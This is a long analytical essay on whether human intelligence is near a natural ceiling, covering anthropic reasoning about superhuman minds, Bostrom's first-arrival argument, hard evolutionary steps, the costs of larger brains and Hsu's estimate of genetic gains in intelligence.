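A designed machine is not a random draw, because engineers test their machines against people, drop the designs that fail and try again. Even if each attempt were a fair draw, the best of 100 attempts would have a 100/101 chance of beating humans. Treating early machines as random draws would have overestimated them, giving a pocket calculator in 1970 an even chance of being more intelligent than a person. A machine's chance depends on the date, the hardware and what engineers know how to do, all of which the assumption of exchangeability leaves out.

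### The mediocrity principle

Whitmire changed his mind about whether humans are "the dumbest guys in the galaxy" because of the mediocrity principle, the principle that we should assume we are typical members of an appropriately chosen reference class unless we have evidence to the contrary. In *Implication of our technological species being first and early* (2017), he took all technological species that exist now as his reference class. He assumed that humans are typical in being the first technological species on their planet and in having acquired technology only recently.

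Whitmire began with the fact that humans are the first technological species on Earth. If technological species usually died out and left the rest of life intact, others would often evolve after them. Whitmire estimated that the Earth offers between 4.6 and 23 opportunities for a technological species to evolve, so the chance of being the first would be between 1/4.6 and 1/23. If technological species usually destroy their biosphere when they die out, each of them is bound to be the first on its planet. Starting from even odds on the two possibilities, Whitmire calculated a probability of between 82 and 96 per cent that they usually destroy it.

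Whitmire then argued from how recently humans became technological. If technological species typically lasted millions of years, ours would be unusually young, having used electronics for only a century. He concluded that the typical species lasts less than about 500 years after it becomes technological. He admits that this figure depends on when someone asks, and that a person asking in a thousand years would get a limit of about 5,000 years.

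These dramatic conclusions are drawn from one species and depend mostly on the assumption that it is typical. Applied to intelligence, the principle yields much less. Whitmire counts a species as typical if it falls within roughly the middle 95 per cent, so humans could still rank near the top or bottom of technological species in intelligence. He also restricts his reference class to biological species, reasoning that humans would be atypical if most technological species were machines. Because he excludes machines for that reason, we can't use his principle to judge whether they could be more intelligent than humans.

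### Self-sampling and self-indication

Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) replaced the vague idea of being typical with the self-sampling assumption, under which you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. The assumption only determines how probable your own situation is under each hypothesis, and doesn't require you to believe that a physical process picked you at random.

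The assumption gives sensible results in simple cases. Suppose 95 per cent of people carry one variant of a gene and 5 per cent carry the other, and you don't know which variant is common. If a test shows which variant you carry, you should be 95 per cent confident that yours is the common one.

The same reasoning applies to superhuman minds. On one hypothesis, 10¹¹ humans will ever live and there are no other observers. On the other, there are also 10¹⁴ superhuman minds. A random observer is certain to be human on the first hypothesis but has only a 1 in 1,001 chance of being human on the second. Since you are human, the self-sampling assumption gives a Bayes factor of 1,001 against the second hypothesis. If you started at even odds, you would now give it a probability of about 0.1 per cent.

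The self-indication assumption cancels this result. Under it, the fact that you exist favours hypotheses on which there are many observers, in proportion to their number. The second hypothesis has 1,001 times as many observers as the first, so your existence favours it by a factor of 1,001. In general, let h be the number of humans, which is the same on both hypotheses, and let N₁ and N₂ be the total numbers of observers. The odds in favour of the superhuman minds are then

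$$\text{prior odds} \times \frac{N_2}{N_1} \times \frac{h/N_2}{h/N_1} = \text{prior odds}.$$

The totals drop out, and being human is no evidence either way.

Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, reject self-indication because of what it implies when people don't know which observers they are. They imagine physicists with two equally plausible theories of the universe, one with a trillion trillion observers and the other with a trillion times as many. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells the physicists not to bother with their planned experiment, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. This conclusion follows from self-indication, and Bostrom and Ćirković think it comes close to refuting the assumption. The physicist Ken Olum, whom they were answering, accepts that the philosopher would be right if the two theories had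 equal priors.

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the statistician Radford Neal proposed using all of one's evidence, including every memory, and asking how likely it is that someone with exactly that evidence exists. This keeps the sensible result about the gene, because a person with your memories is more likely to carry the common variant. But it removes the evidence against superhuman minds, because the same humans, with the same memories, exist on both hypotheses. That seems the better answer here. Neal's method doesn't fully avoid the presumptuous philosopher problem, since larger populations make it more likely that someone with your exact memories exists. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) uses the method interchangeably with self-indication.

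### Typical observers in untypical species

A random observer probably doesn't belong to a typical species, even under the self-sampling assumption. *The Size Distribution of Inhabited Planets* (Simpson, 2015) compares species with countries. More than 98 per cent of people live in a country more populous than the median country, because large countries contain most of the people. In the same way, most observers belong to species that produce unusually many observers. If humans are a random draw from observers, humanity is probably one of those species.

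Simpson used this reasoning to estimate the size of intelligent aliens. Larger animals need more food, so they live at lower densities, and they also tend to live longer, so fewer individuals are born in a given time. He combined the two effects by assuming that the number of new individuals is inversely proportional to body mass, so a species whose members weigh 140 kg would produce half as many as one whose members weigh 70 kg. A randomly drawn observer is therefore more likely to come from a small species, which means humans are probably smaller than most intelligent species. Simpson estimated that the median intelligent species has a body mass of 314 kg, about the same as a polar bear.

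Simpson's figure depends heavily on how much intelligent species differ in mass. He allowed for anything from the variation among great apes to a far wider spread. If aliens varied only as much as great apes do, his method would give a typical mass of about 90 kg, hardly more than a human's.

We could in principle use the same method to estimate how intelligent humans are compared with other species. Suppose that the more intelligent half of all technological species have ten billion members each and the less intelligent half have one billion each. A random observer then has a 10/11 chance of belonging to the more intelligent half. Under self-sampling, humans would probably be more intelligent than the typical species, and the chance that the next species we met would be more intelligent than humans would fall from 50 to about 30 per cent.

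But nobody knows whether more intelligent species produce more observers. Simpson calls the net effect unclear, because intelligence leads to technology that can support larger populations but could also let individuals live much longer, which would push the bias the other way. If members of the more intelligent species in the example lived ten times as long, both halves would produce new individuals at the same rate and the bias would vanish.

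### Choosing the reference class

The self-sampling assumption gives no answer until we decide which observers belong in the reference class. Pereira (2017) ran into this problem in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, where he argued that people will probably never create a superintelligent AI. If they did, he reasoned, there would soon be many, and their conscious experience would far exceed that of humans, so a typical experience would belong to a machine. Since we are humans, he concluded that such machines probably don't come to dominate.

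Animals are a difficulty for this argument. They vastly outnumber humans, and many of them are probably conscious, so a random observer on Earth would almost certainly not be human. Pereira responds by weighting each mind by how much conscious experience it has, so one human counts for more than one mouse. He concedes that it is an open question whether this is enough to make humans typical.

The example with 10¹¹ humans shows how much these choices affect the result. The number of animals in the table, 10¹⁷, is only illustrative and is the same under both hypotheses.

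| Reference class | Bayes factor against superhuman minds |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 1 |
| Humans and superhuman minds, counted equally | 1,001 |
| The same, with each superhuman mind counted as a thousand humans | about 1,000,000 |
| Humans, superhuman minds and animals, all counted equally | 1.001 |

Adding the animals almost eliminates the evidence because being human is then very unlikely on both hypotheses. Under self-indication, the factor is 1 in every row because the total cancels out, whichever minds it includes.

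Superhuman minds may not belong in the reference class. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) argues that the class must at least include every observer whose situation you can't tell apart from your own. You know that you are not a superhuman mind, so this minimum doesn't include superhuman minds. Machines that aren't conscious would not be observers, however intelligent they were. Pereira considers the possibility that intelligent machines wouldn't be conscious, but doubts the best-known argument for it, the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man follows rules for handling Chinese symbols without understanding them.

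Whitmire would also leave out minds that don't exist yet. He compares people to his laptop, which is not a random draw from all the computers that will ever exist, because it could only exist now. Pereira had already used a case from the philosopher John Leslie to answer the more general objection that the future doesn't exist yet. Three people receive emeralds in one century, and five thousand others receive them several centuries later. Someone who has an emerald but doesn't know the century should bet on the later one, even though the five thousand would not yet exist if the bet were wrong. The case shows that future people can matter to the reasoning of someone who doesn't know the date, but it is less clear that they matter to ours, since we know the date and that we are human.

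Even if Pereira's argument worked, it would support a conclusion about how many superhuman minds will exist, not about how intelligent a mind can be. Superhuman machines could be possible even if nobody ever builds one.

### Whether humans are typical

The physicist David Deutsch (2005) objects to the idea that humans are typical. In a TEDGlobal talk, he disputed Stephen Hawking's remark that humans are just a chemical scum on the surface of a typical planet. Deutsch pointed out that a typical place in the universe is in the space between galaxies, which is completely dark, less than three degrees above absolute zero and emptier than the best vacuum anyone can make on Earth. He also called humans "chemical scum that's different", because a human brain can contain an accurate explanation of a quasar billions of light years away, though the two are physically about as different as things can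 be.

Deutsch's point about empty space doesn't count against the self-sampling assumption, because there are no observers there to sample. He was criticizing a broader idea, the "Principle of Mediocrity". As Maden (2022) explains, Deutsch uses this term in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) for the attitude that nothing about humanity is significant in the cosmic scheme of things. Humans could be significant in that sense and still have average intelligence for a technological species.

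The point about explanation is a stronger objection to the statistical principle, because it is evidence that humans are unusual in the respect we want to know about. Whitmire accepts that such evidence overrides mediocrity. When critics objected that humans are not typical of objects weighing between 10 and 100 kg, he replied that they had chosen the example because they already knew about humans and rocks. He prefers the example of pulsars, which are stars that emit regular radio pulses. The first one astronomers discovered, in 1967, had a period of 1.3 seconds, and the average turned out to be about 0.8 seconds, so anyone who had assumed that it was typical would have been roughly right.

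The assumption that humans are typical does worse when tested on animals. Someone who knew only that humans were an animal species, and assumed they were typical, would have guessed that they had about average intelligence for an animal. That guess would have been badly wrong, because a species must be unusually intelligent to ask how intelligent it is. We can avoid the mistake by limiting the reference class to species that can ask the question, but humans are the only such species we know of.

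## Are humans only just intelligent enough to build a civilisation?

Treating humans as a random draw ignores the fact that they were the first species on Earth to start a technological civilisation. The first species intelligent enough to do this was probably only just intelligent enough. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom wrote that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (as quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*), rather than the smartest possible biological species. He added that humans filled that niche because they got there first, not because they are in any sense optimally adapted to it.

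*How intelligent are we?* (2018), a post on the blog Technically Exists, explains the reasoning. Evolution took about 50 million years and major structural changes to get from the brains of rat-like creatures to those of chimpanzees, but only about 5 million years and minor changes to get from there to human brains. Such a gradual process was unlikely to end exactly when civilisation began. Farming is only about 12,000 years old, too short a time for evolution to have made people noticeably more intelligent. If less intelligence had been enough, civilisation would have started earlier, and the people asking this question would be less intelligent than we are.

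The argument has three premises: intelligence rose gradually among our ancestors, building a civilisation requires some minimum level of intelligence, and our ancestors built one soon after reaching that level. Suppose the minimum is 100 on some scale and a lineage gains one point every 100,000 years. If its members start a civilisation within 100,000 years of reaching 100, their intelligence will then be between 100 and 101.

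### How far above the threshold humans could be

The same reasoning gives a general bound. Let r be the fastest rate at which intelligence has risen since our ancestors crossed the threshold, and d the time from the crossing until today. Then

$$\text{excess over the threshold} \le r \times d.$$

Nobody can measure the intelligence of extinct ancestors, so the usual rough proxy is brain volume. It rose from about 450 cubic centimetres three million years ago to about 1,350 today, an average of 300 cubic centimetres per million years.

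| If our ancestors crossed the threshold | Volume gained since | Share of today's volume |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 years ago, when farming began | 4 cm³ | 0.3% |
| 115,000 years ago, when the previous warm period ended | 35 cm³ | 2.6% |
| 300,000 years ago, when the earliest known *Homo sapiens* lived | 90 cm³ | 6.7% |

These figures assume that brains gained the same number of cubic centimetres in every period. If they grew by a constant percentage instead, the first figure rises to 0.4 per cent and the last to about 10 per cent.

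The farming row gives only a lower bound on how far humans exceed the threshold. People who farm must already be above it, so the start of farming is the latest possible date for the crossing and gives the smallest possible excess. An upper bound needs the earliest possible date. If we dated the crossing of the threshold for industry to the Industrial Revolution, about 250 years ago, humans would appear to be within a hundredth of a per cent of that threshold, but nobody thinks that people only became clever enough to build steam engines in the eighteenth century.

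### When the crossing happened

*Homo sapiens* existed for well over 200,000 years before anyone farmed or built a city. One explanation is that people weren't yet intelligent enough. Another is that early farmers needed the stable growing seasons that followed the last glacial period, which lasted from about 115,000 to about 12,000 years ago.

The dates when farming began favour the climate explanation. Within a few thousand years of the end of the ice age, people in the Near East, Mexico and several other regions took up farming without any contact with one another. It would be a strange coincidence if these populations had all evolved the necessary intelligence at the same time. Their common ancestors probably had it tens of thousands of years earlier, and the new climate let their descendants use it to farm. If so, 0.3 per cent is too low.

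Defenders of Bostrom's argument can point to the previous warm period, about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, which left no trace of farming. If people didn't farm then because they weren't intelligent enough, they crossed the threshold later, and the excess is at most about 2.6 per cent. But they might have had too few people or too little knowledge. Farmers need to know which plants to sow, how to store grain and how to keep animals, which is more than anyone works out in one lifetime. Small, scattered groups also lose inventions more easily than large ones. The people of 130,000 years ago might have been as capable as we are but had less useful knowledge to learn from their parents.

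The intelligence threshold for civilisation also depends on a species' body and environment. A species with hands, a warm climate and wild wheat can start a civilisation with less intelligence than one with flippers. The threshold fell when the climate improved, and people, who had kept evolving through the ice age, might then have been comfortably above the threshold.

Even so, the excess is not large, at least in brain volume. Perhaps the common ancestor of humans and Neanderthals, which lived around 600,000 years ago, could have started a civilisation in better circumstances. If brains grew at the average rate, they have grown since then by only about 13 per cent of their present volume. An error in that growth rate could weaken the argument more than an error in when the ancestor lived.

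### Steady growth or a sudden jump

Three million years of fossils give an average rate, but the bound requires the fastest rate since our lineage crossed the threshold. If intelligence rose in bursts, the fastest rate could be much higher than the average. For example, a lineage might stay at 60 for a million years and then acquire language, which takes it to 100 in a few thousand years. If the threshold were 65, its members would end up 35 points above it almost at once, however soon they started a civilisation.

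Technically Exists takes the small structural differences between chimpanzee and human brains as a sign of gradual change. They are reasonable evidence that anatomy changed gradually, but weaker evidence that ability did, because a small change in a brain could make a large difference to what an animal can learn. The first species to reach the threshold for building a civilisation is also likely to be one whose intelligence was rising unusually fast, so the typical rate among mammals would be too low an estimate for our ancestors.

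Brain volume is a crude proxy for intelligence in any case. Elephants have much larger brains than people, and Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours. We can measure progress in time instead. If our ancestors took 5 million years to get from roughly a chimpanzee's level to ours, the last 300,000 years were 6 per cent of that time. If we still assume steady progress, humans are above the threshold by at most 6 per cent of the distance between chimpanzees and people. We don't know whether that is a lot. A species that far below us might seem much like us, or it might be unable to learn algebra.

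### From the threshold to the ceiling

Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that humans are just above the threshold. In the first example, a species would start a civilisation at 101 whether the ceiling is 105 or 10,000. Its position near the threshold is equally probable in both cases, so the Bayes factor between a low and a high ceiling is 1.

To reach a conclusion about the ceiling, Technically Exists adds that the minimum intelligence for civilisation is unlikely to be the maximum that the laws of physics allow. This is plausible, because the minimum depends on how hard it is to farm and make tools, while the maximum depends on what matter can compute. But the probability that the two levels nearly coincide depends on the prior. If humans are just above the minimum, the levels nearly coincide when the ceiling is, say, less than 10 per cent above the human level. The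 share prior, under which humans are equally likely to have reached any share of the ceiling, gives this a probability of 9 per cent. The log prior with an upper bound of a million gives it 0.7 per cent.

Bostrom separately wrote that there is no reason to suppose humans have reached the highest cognitive effectiveness attainable in a biological system, a sentence listed in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*. The first-arrival argument supports him. If humans started a civilisation as soon as they could, their present intelligence could simply be the level they had reached when history began, rather than the limit of what evolution could achieve after ages of perfecting it.

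The argument is more useful for estimating how humans rank among evolved technological species. The first such species on each planet would have started just above its own threshold for building a civilisation. If those thresholds are similar, species that have only recently crossed them have about the same intelligence, and only species that have had much longer to evolve, or have altered their own brains, would be far ahead of us.

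### Whether culture stops the rise

In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), the writer James Miles argues that natural evolution would not make any species more intelligent than humans. In his account, clever primates are good at cheating one another, and small groups limit the opportunities for it, so baboons usually live in groups of no more than a couple of hundred and chimpanzees rarely in groups of more than a hundred. Advanced language, writing and scholarship need far larger groups with a division of labour, so the limit on group size puts a low ceiling on the intelligence of other animals. Humans got past that ceiling through a rare evolutionary event, which Miles, following the biologist John Maynard Smith, connects with language.

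Miles then argues for a second ceiling. Once brains are complex enough for shared ideas, culture replaces kinship in holding groups together, and groups can grow from a hundred relatives to hundreds of thousands of strangers. He claims that behaviour is then no longer an expression of natural selection, so there is no selection pressure to become more intelligent. On his account, any other intelligent species in the universe would have stopped at the same point, with an average IQ of around 100, even if its technology were far better than ours.

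Although their conclusions differ, Miles and Bostrom both think that humans have roughly the intelligence at which culture took off. Bostrom's argument requires only that too little time has passed since then for further change, while Miles holds that no amount of time would be enough.

The weak step is the claim that selection stops. Natural selection continues wherever people inherit differences that affect how many children they raise, and culture can create such differences. After people began keeping cattle, genes that let adults digest milk spread in several populations. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, cite work from 2007 on recently accelerating adaptive selection in humans. This counts against the idea that culture stops natural selection, but it doesn't show that selection has favoured intelligence, and it is consistent with intelligence falling.

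The change in group size doesn't establish it either. Even if ideas determine who belongs to a group, some members can still have more surviving children than others. Miles himself writes that individual selection outweighs group selection in almost every situation, and individual selection can continue inside a nation of millions.

Even if selection for intelligence stops when culture takes over, species everywhere would have the same intelligence only if culture took over at the same level everywhere. A gradual rise in intelligence would explain why all species stop at about the same level, but Miles rejects this. Miles thinks that human intelligence came from a discontinuity and could not lie on any scale of primate cleverness. A jump could take one species slightly past the point where culture becomes possible and another far past it.

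A halt in selection also wouldn't mean that brains had reached the limit of what they can do. People could still raise human intelligence by choosing or editing genes, and engineers can select machines for capability directly. Miles doesn't claim that his second ceiling would hold back artificial minds. He worries that they would probably lack compassion, which he attributes to the same rare event that produced human intelligence.

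### Why a lucky species would not notice its luck

The first-arrival argument assumes that the rise to the threshold was an ordinary event, and so do some arguments about AI. Shulman and Bostrom discuss one defended by Hans Moravec and David Chalmers, who argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, human engineers can probably produce it too, and before long. This works only if evolution didn't require extraordinary luck.

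Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In the first, a smooth path of small improvements leads from primitive nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. In the second, workable designs are so rare that only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life develop it. Either way, every evolved civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors, because planets where evolution failed to produce intelligence have no one to observe the failure. The fact that humans evolved therefore doesn't help distinguish the two possibilities, unless one accepts the self-indication assumption, which favours the first by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ because it has more observers.

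Speed is a poor guide to difficulty for the same reason. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. The people who succeed, who are the only ones we hear about, spend about the same time on each of the three hardest locks, roughly 0.2 or 0.3 of an hour, because anyone who took longer ran out of time. Even a lock that normally takes a million years would look no harder than those three.

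Biologists' equivalent of a hard lock is a "hard step". *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines it as an essential random event so rare that its typical waiting time is much longer than the time available, so that on most planets it never happens. If a planet needs n hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among the planets that succeed before their habitable period T ends, the share that have done so by time t is therefore

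$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{n}.$$

About 4.4 billion of Earth's roughly 5.5 billion habitable years have passed, or four fifths. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of planets like Earth that develop intelligence would do so this early. With twenty steps the formula gives about 1 per cent, and with a hundred it gives about 2 in 10 billion. So evolution may have needed a few extremely lucky events, but it probably didn't need luck at every stage.

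The model also limits how much luck could have occurred recently. On successful planets, hard steps tend to be spread across the whole history of life. If there were seven and the last has just happened, there is a less than 1 per cent chance that any of the other six also happened within the past 6 million years. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that probably at most one hard step has occurred since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor.

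One is enough to matter for the first-arrival argument. If there was none, ordinary evolution took apes to the threshold, and a gradual rise is a reasonable assumption. If there was one, it might have been the kind of jump that Miles describes, and humans could have landed well above the threshold. (It need not have been a large jump. A step can be improbable and still make only a small difference to intelligence.)

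### Clever animals outside the human line

Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, but not that it evolved in other lineages, such as crows. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently. In their example, suppose we initially think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on all planets with observers like us or on only 1 per cent of them. Humans could have evolved without echolocation, so finding it on Earth is 100 times as probable if it evolves on all such planets, which gives a Bayes factor of 100.

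Several lineages have evolved impressive intelligence independently. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. The line that led to crows and ravens separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have a sense of number and pass the mirror test by recognising their own reflection.

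These cases suggest that complex learning and tool use are not extraordinarily hard to evolve once animals have nervous systems. They don't show that nervous systems were easy to evolve, since all these lineages inherited them from the same ancestor. That ancestor may also have had some lucky feature that nobody has noticed. For example, the eyes of humans, octopuses and fruit flies all use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which their common ancestor already had, so eyes are a less clear case of something evolving repeatedly than they seem.

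In slides on the same subject, Shulman gives three ways to read the evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve relatively easily from a flatworm-like ancestor. Or the intelligence of octopuses, crows and chimpanzees may evolve easily, with a hard step between them and humans. Or our common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain, in which case observers would find clever relatives all around them even if that brain had evolved only by great luck much earlier.

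The main gap in the evidence is that no other lineage has reached human-level intelligence. Miles takes this as a sign that the event is rare, calling humans one species in more than a billion. But the first species to build a civilisation can prevent others from doing so. Humans occupy the niche of dominant tool-user and have caused mass extinctions, which Shulman and Bostrom say include all the other hominids. Most civilisations would therefore have no intellectual equals on their planet, even if the last step from clever animal to civilisation were easy.

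The timing of that last step is some evidence of how hard it was. Suppose that animals about as clever as elephants and crows have existed for 50 million years and that Earth will stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. If the last step is hard but does happen, it is about equally likely to happen at any point in those 1,150 million years, so the chance that it happens in the first 50 million is about 4 per cent. An easy step would very probably happen that soon, so the timing favours an easy last step by a factor of more than 20. The factor is smaller if the time available is shorter. Shulman and Bostrom note that some natural event could have ended Earth's habitability for large animals much sooner. If only another 200 million years remained, a hard step that does happen would have a 20 per cent chance of happening this early, and the factor would be at most 5.

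## Has natural selection brought human intelligence close to a limit?

Even if humans crossed the civilisation threshold only recently, they could be close to the highest intelligence that a brain can support. More intelligence would presumably have helped our ancestors find food and outwit rivals. If it had also had few drawbacks, the people who had it would have left more children, and by now everyone would have it. Most people still find algebra hard, so more intelligence must have had too many drawbacks, brought too little benefit or been impossible for evolution to produce. This suggests a nearby limit only if evolution could have produced more intelligence and every brain would face the same drawbacks.

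### How fast selection works

Suppose a mutation makes people slightly more intelligent, and each copy of it raises the expected number of surviving children by a fraction s. In a population of N people, it spreads from a single copy to nearly everyone in about

$$\frac{2\ln(2N)}{s}$$

generations. Geneticists often put the effective size of the ancestral human population at around 10,000. With an advantage of 1 per cent, the mutation would take about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, so a mutation like this that gained a foothold early on would be universal today.

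But a helpful change first has to appear and survive while it is rare. A given letter of DNA changes only about once in every 80 million times it is copied. In a population of 10,000 people, who carry 20,000 copies of the genome, a particular change would therefore appear about once in 4,000 generations. Even with a 1 per cent advantage, it would then have a 98 per cent chance of dying out by chance while still rare. On average, one particular helpful change would need about 5 million years to appear and become established.

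So natural selection hasn't had time to act on every possible small change to the human brain. The argument for a nearby limit is stronger for effects that many different mutations could produce. If a hundred different mutations could each make the brain a little larger, one would take hold about every 50,000 years. If brains still didn't grow, larger ones probably had a disadvantage.

### Algernon's law

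In *Algernon's Law*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996) turned this reasoning into a rule: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." He named it after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. The writer Gwern Branwen later applied the rule to drugs and supplements that people take to increase intelligence.

Yudkowsky argued that the brain is at a local optimum, where every small change reduces fitness. He thought that all the major natural mutations had already occurred, so any simple one that gave a huge boost to intelligence must have had harmful side effects. The waiting times above make it doubtful that any particular mutation has already occurred. Even if they all have, we still wouldn't know how good other designs could be, since evolution could reach those only by passing through worse ones first.

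The law's wording also allows exceptions. It doesn't rule out small or complicated improvements, and an evolutionary disadvantage may not matter to the person who has it. Yudkowsky himself called the law a tool for people planning enhancements, not a physical law like the speed of light.

### Why more of an ability can be worse

Some trade-offs come from the task itself. Imagine someone who picks a share 1 − e^(−0.6t) of the berries on a bush in t minutes and needs 5 minutes to walk to the next bush. The average yield, in bushes per minute, is

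$$\frac{1-e^{-0.6t}}{t+5}.$$

The best strategy is to leave each bush after about 2.9 minutes, having picked 83 per cent of its berries. Someone who stays twice as long picks 97 per cent but gathers berries 14 per cent more slowly overall. Many mental tasks involve the same choice between persisting and moving on, so greater persistence can make people worse at them. This may be why drugs that improve concentration don't help everyone. In 2005, Randall, Shneerson and File tested modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, and only the volunteers with lower IQs improved.

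Machines face this trade-off too, because they also must decide when to give up on an approach. But the trade-off doesn't set a limit on ability. Someone who picks twice as fast, and leaves each bush at the best time for that speed, gets a 25 per cent higher yield.

Other trade-offs arise because abilities compete for the same brain tissue. Suppose two abilities share 100 units of tissue, and performance in each is the square root of its share. With an even split, both score 7.07. Moving 10 units from the second to the first raises the first to 7.75 and lowers the second to 6.32. The loss is larger than the gain, so selection would favour the even split. But the total falls by only 0.5 per cent, while the first ability improves by nearly 10 per cent, so someone who cared mainly about that ability would prefer the uneven split.

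An ability can also interfere with others. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevsky, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevsky found faces hard to remember because each change of expression made them look different to him. His case suggests that forgetting details helps people recognise what stays the same, although one unusual case isn't enough to show that every excellent memory has this drawback.

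### What a larger brain costs

The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, according to Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*. In newborns it accounts for 60 per cent of metabolism. An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, so a brain 50 per cent larger would need about 10 watts more if energy use rose in proportion to size. That is about 200 kilocalories a day, or roughly one chocolate bar. Most people in rich countries could easily eat that much more, but needing the extra food could have been fatal for ancestors who often went hungry.

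The benefit of a larger brain may also have been small. Bostrom and Sandberg put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.33. Even if that correlation were entirely due to brain size improving cognitive ability, a brain one standard deviation larger than average would add only about 5 IQ points.

Birth also constrains brain size, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal and a much wider pelvis would make it harder to walk upright. Babies' brains could instead grow more after birth, but children would then mature later and depend on their parents for longer. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that this slower development was far riskier for our ancestors than it is today.

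Larger brains also need more wiring. If every neuron were connected to every other, doubling the number of neurons would quadruple the number of connections. Real brains avoid this by connecting neurons mostly to their neighbours, but the remaining long connections take up space and slow the brain down. At 100 metres per second, a signal takes 1.5 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres. Doubling the length, width and height of the brain would double that delay.

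Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but they can't shrink much further. The blogger Kaura notes in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* that neurons in the human cortex are already close to the size at which random misfiring becomes a serious problem. This happens because ion channels, the tiny gates that produce a neuron's electrical signals, sometimes open spontaneously.

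The neurobiologist Michel Hofman argues that humans have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence. But in his own model of the cortex, processing power rises until the brain reaches roughly 3,500 cubic centimetres, more than twice its present size. If the model is right, limits on wiring don't explain why our brains stopped growing where they did, and the need for food and the difficulty of childbirth are more likely reasons.

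### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg use the same reasoning to test proposals for enhancing people. They ask of any supposed improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?", and call this the "evolutionary optimality challenge". They think a good answer will usually be that conditions have changed, that our goals differ from what evolution selects for, or that we have tools that weren't available to evolution.

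Conditions have changed a great deal since our ancestors were hunter-gatherers. Food is plentiful in rich countries, and a caesarean section can deliver a baby whose head is too large for the birth canal. A change that made the brain grow slightly more before birth might therefore be harmless now, even if it would once have killed mothers and children. The demands on the brain have also changed. Bostrom and Sandberg note that hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten. Writing is about 5,500 years old, or some 220 generations, so brains have had very little time to adapt to it.

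This answer doesn't work for every enhancement. For example, stimulants let people sleep less, which could do harm that extra food wouldn't repair. We no longer need to save energy as our ancestors did, but sleep has functions besides saving energy, and nobody fully understands them.

Our goals also differ from reproductive success. People may value mathematical talent, for example, far more than its effect on their number of descendants would justify. Bostrom and Sandberg compare someone adapting the brain to such goals to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could turn a BMW into a crude device for collecting rain. Yudkowsky suggests, more speculatively, that people get bored and tired of mental work partly because ancestors who could concentrate on any goal indefinitely would often have neglected having children. If so, removing that restraint could let people do much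 more intellectual work without making their brains any better at reasoning.

Finally, engineers can make changes that evolution couldn't. If an improvement requires two mutations, each harmful without the other, selection tends to remove each one before they can come together, but a genetic engineer could introduce both at once. Engineers can also use materials that were unavailable to evolution. No animal has evolved copper nerves, although signals travel about a million times faster along a copper wire than along a nerve fibre. Bostrom and Sandberg recommend caution with this kind of argument, because evolution has often achieved with primitive means what engineers still can't.

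An answer to the challenge shows that an improvement is possible, but not how large it could be. A change that meets the challenge could easily add only 5 IQ points.

### Hsu's estimate

The physicist Stephen Hsu argued in 2014 that genetic changes could produce enormous gains in intelligence. People differ in intelligence partly because of many genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Hsu supposed that there are about 10,000 of these variants and asked what would happen if one person had the favourable version of every one.

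We can model this with 10,000 coin tosses, where heads stands for the favourable version. The average number of heads is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50, so someone with all 10,000 favourable versions would be 100 standard deviations above the average. In general, with N equally important variants that are each as likely to be favourable as not, the maximum is √N standard deviations above the average. Nobody has ever come close to this maximum because the chance of tossing 10,000 heads in a row is practically zero.

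Hsu put the possible gain at roughly 100 standard deviations, or more than 1,000 IQ points. These are genetic standard deviations, which are smaller than the IQ scale's standard deviation of 15 points because environments also cause differences in IQ. If genes account for half of the variance, a genetic standard deviation is about 10.6 points, and the gain is about 1,060.

Selection might have failed to fix these variants because their effects are so small. In the coin model, one variant is worth a fiftieth of a standard deviation. If an extra standard deviation of intelligence brought 10 per cent more surviving children, a single variant would bring only 0.2 per cent more and, by the formula above, would take about 250,000 years to spread. Many favourable variants could still be spreading. Or they might not be spreading at all, because they cause harm elsewhere in the body. In that case,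 someone with all of them would also suffer all of those harms.

The main objection is that the effects may not add up so far outside the observed range. Geneticists estimate a variant's effect by comparing people who have ordinary mixtures of other variants. A variant that makes neurons grow more connections may help an ordinary brain but do nothing, or cause seizures, in a brain that already has thousands of similar variants. An IQ of 1,000 also has no clear meaning, because IQ scores are based on how people rank against one another and there are no people at that level to compare.

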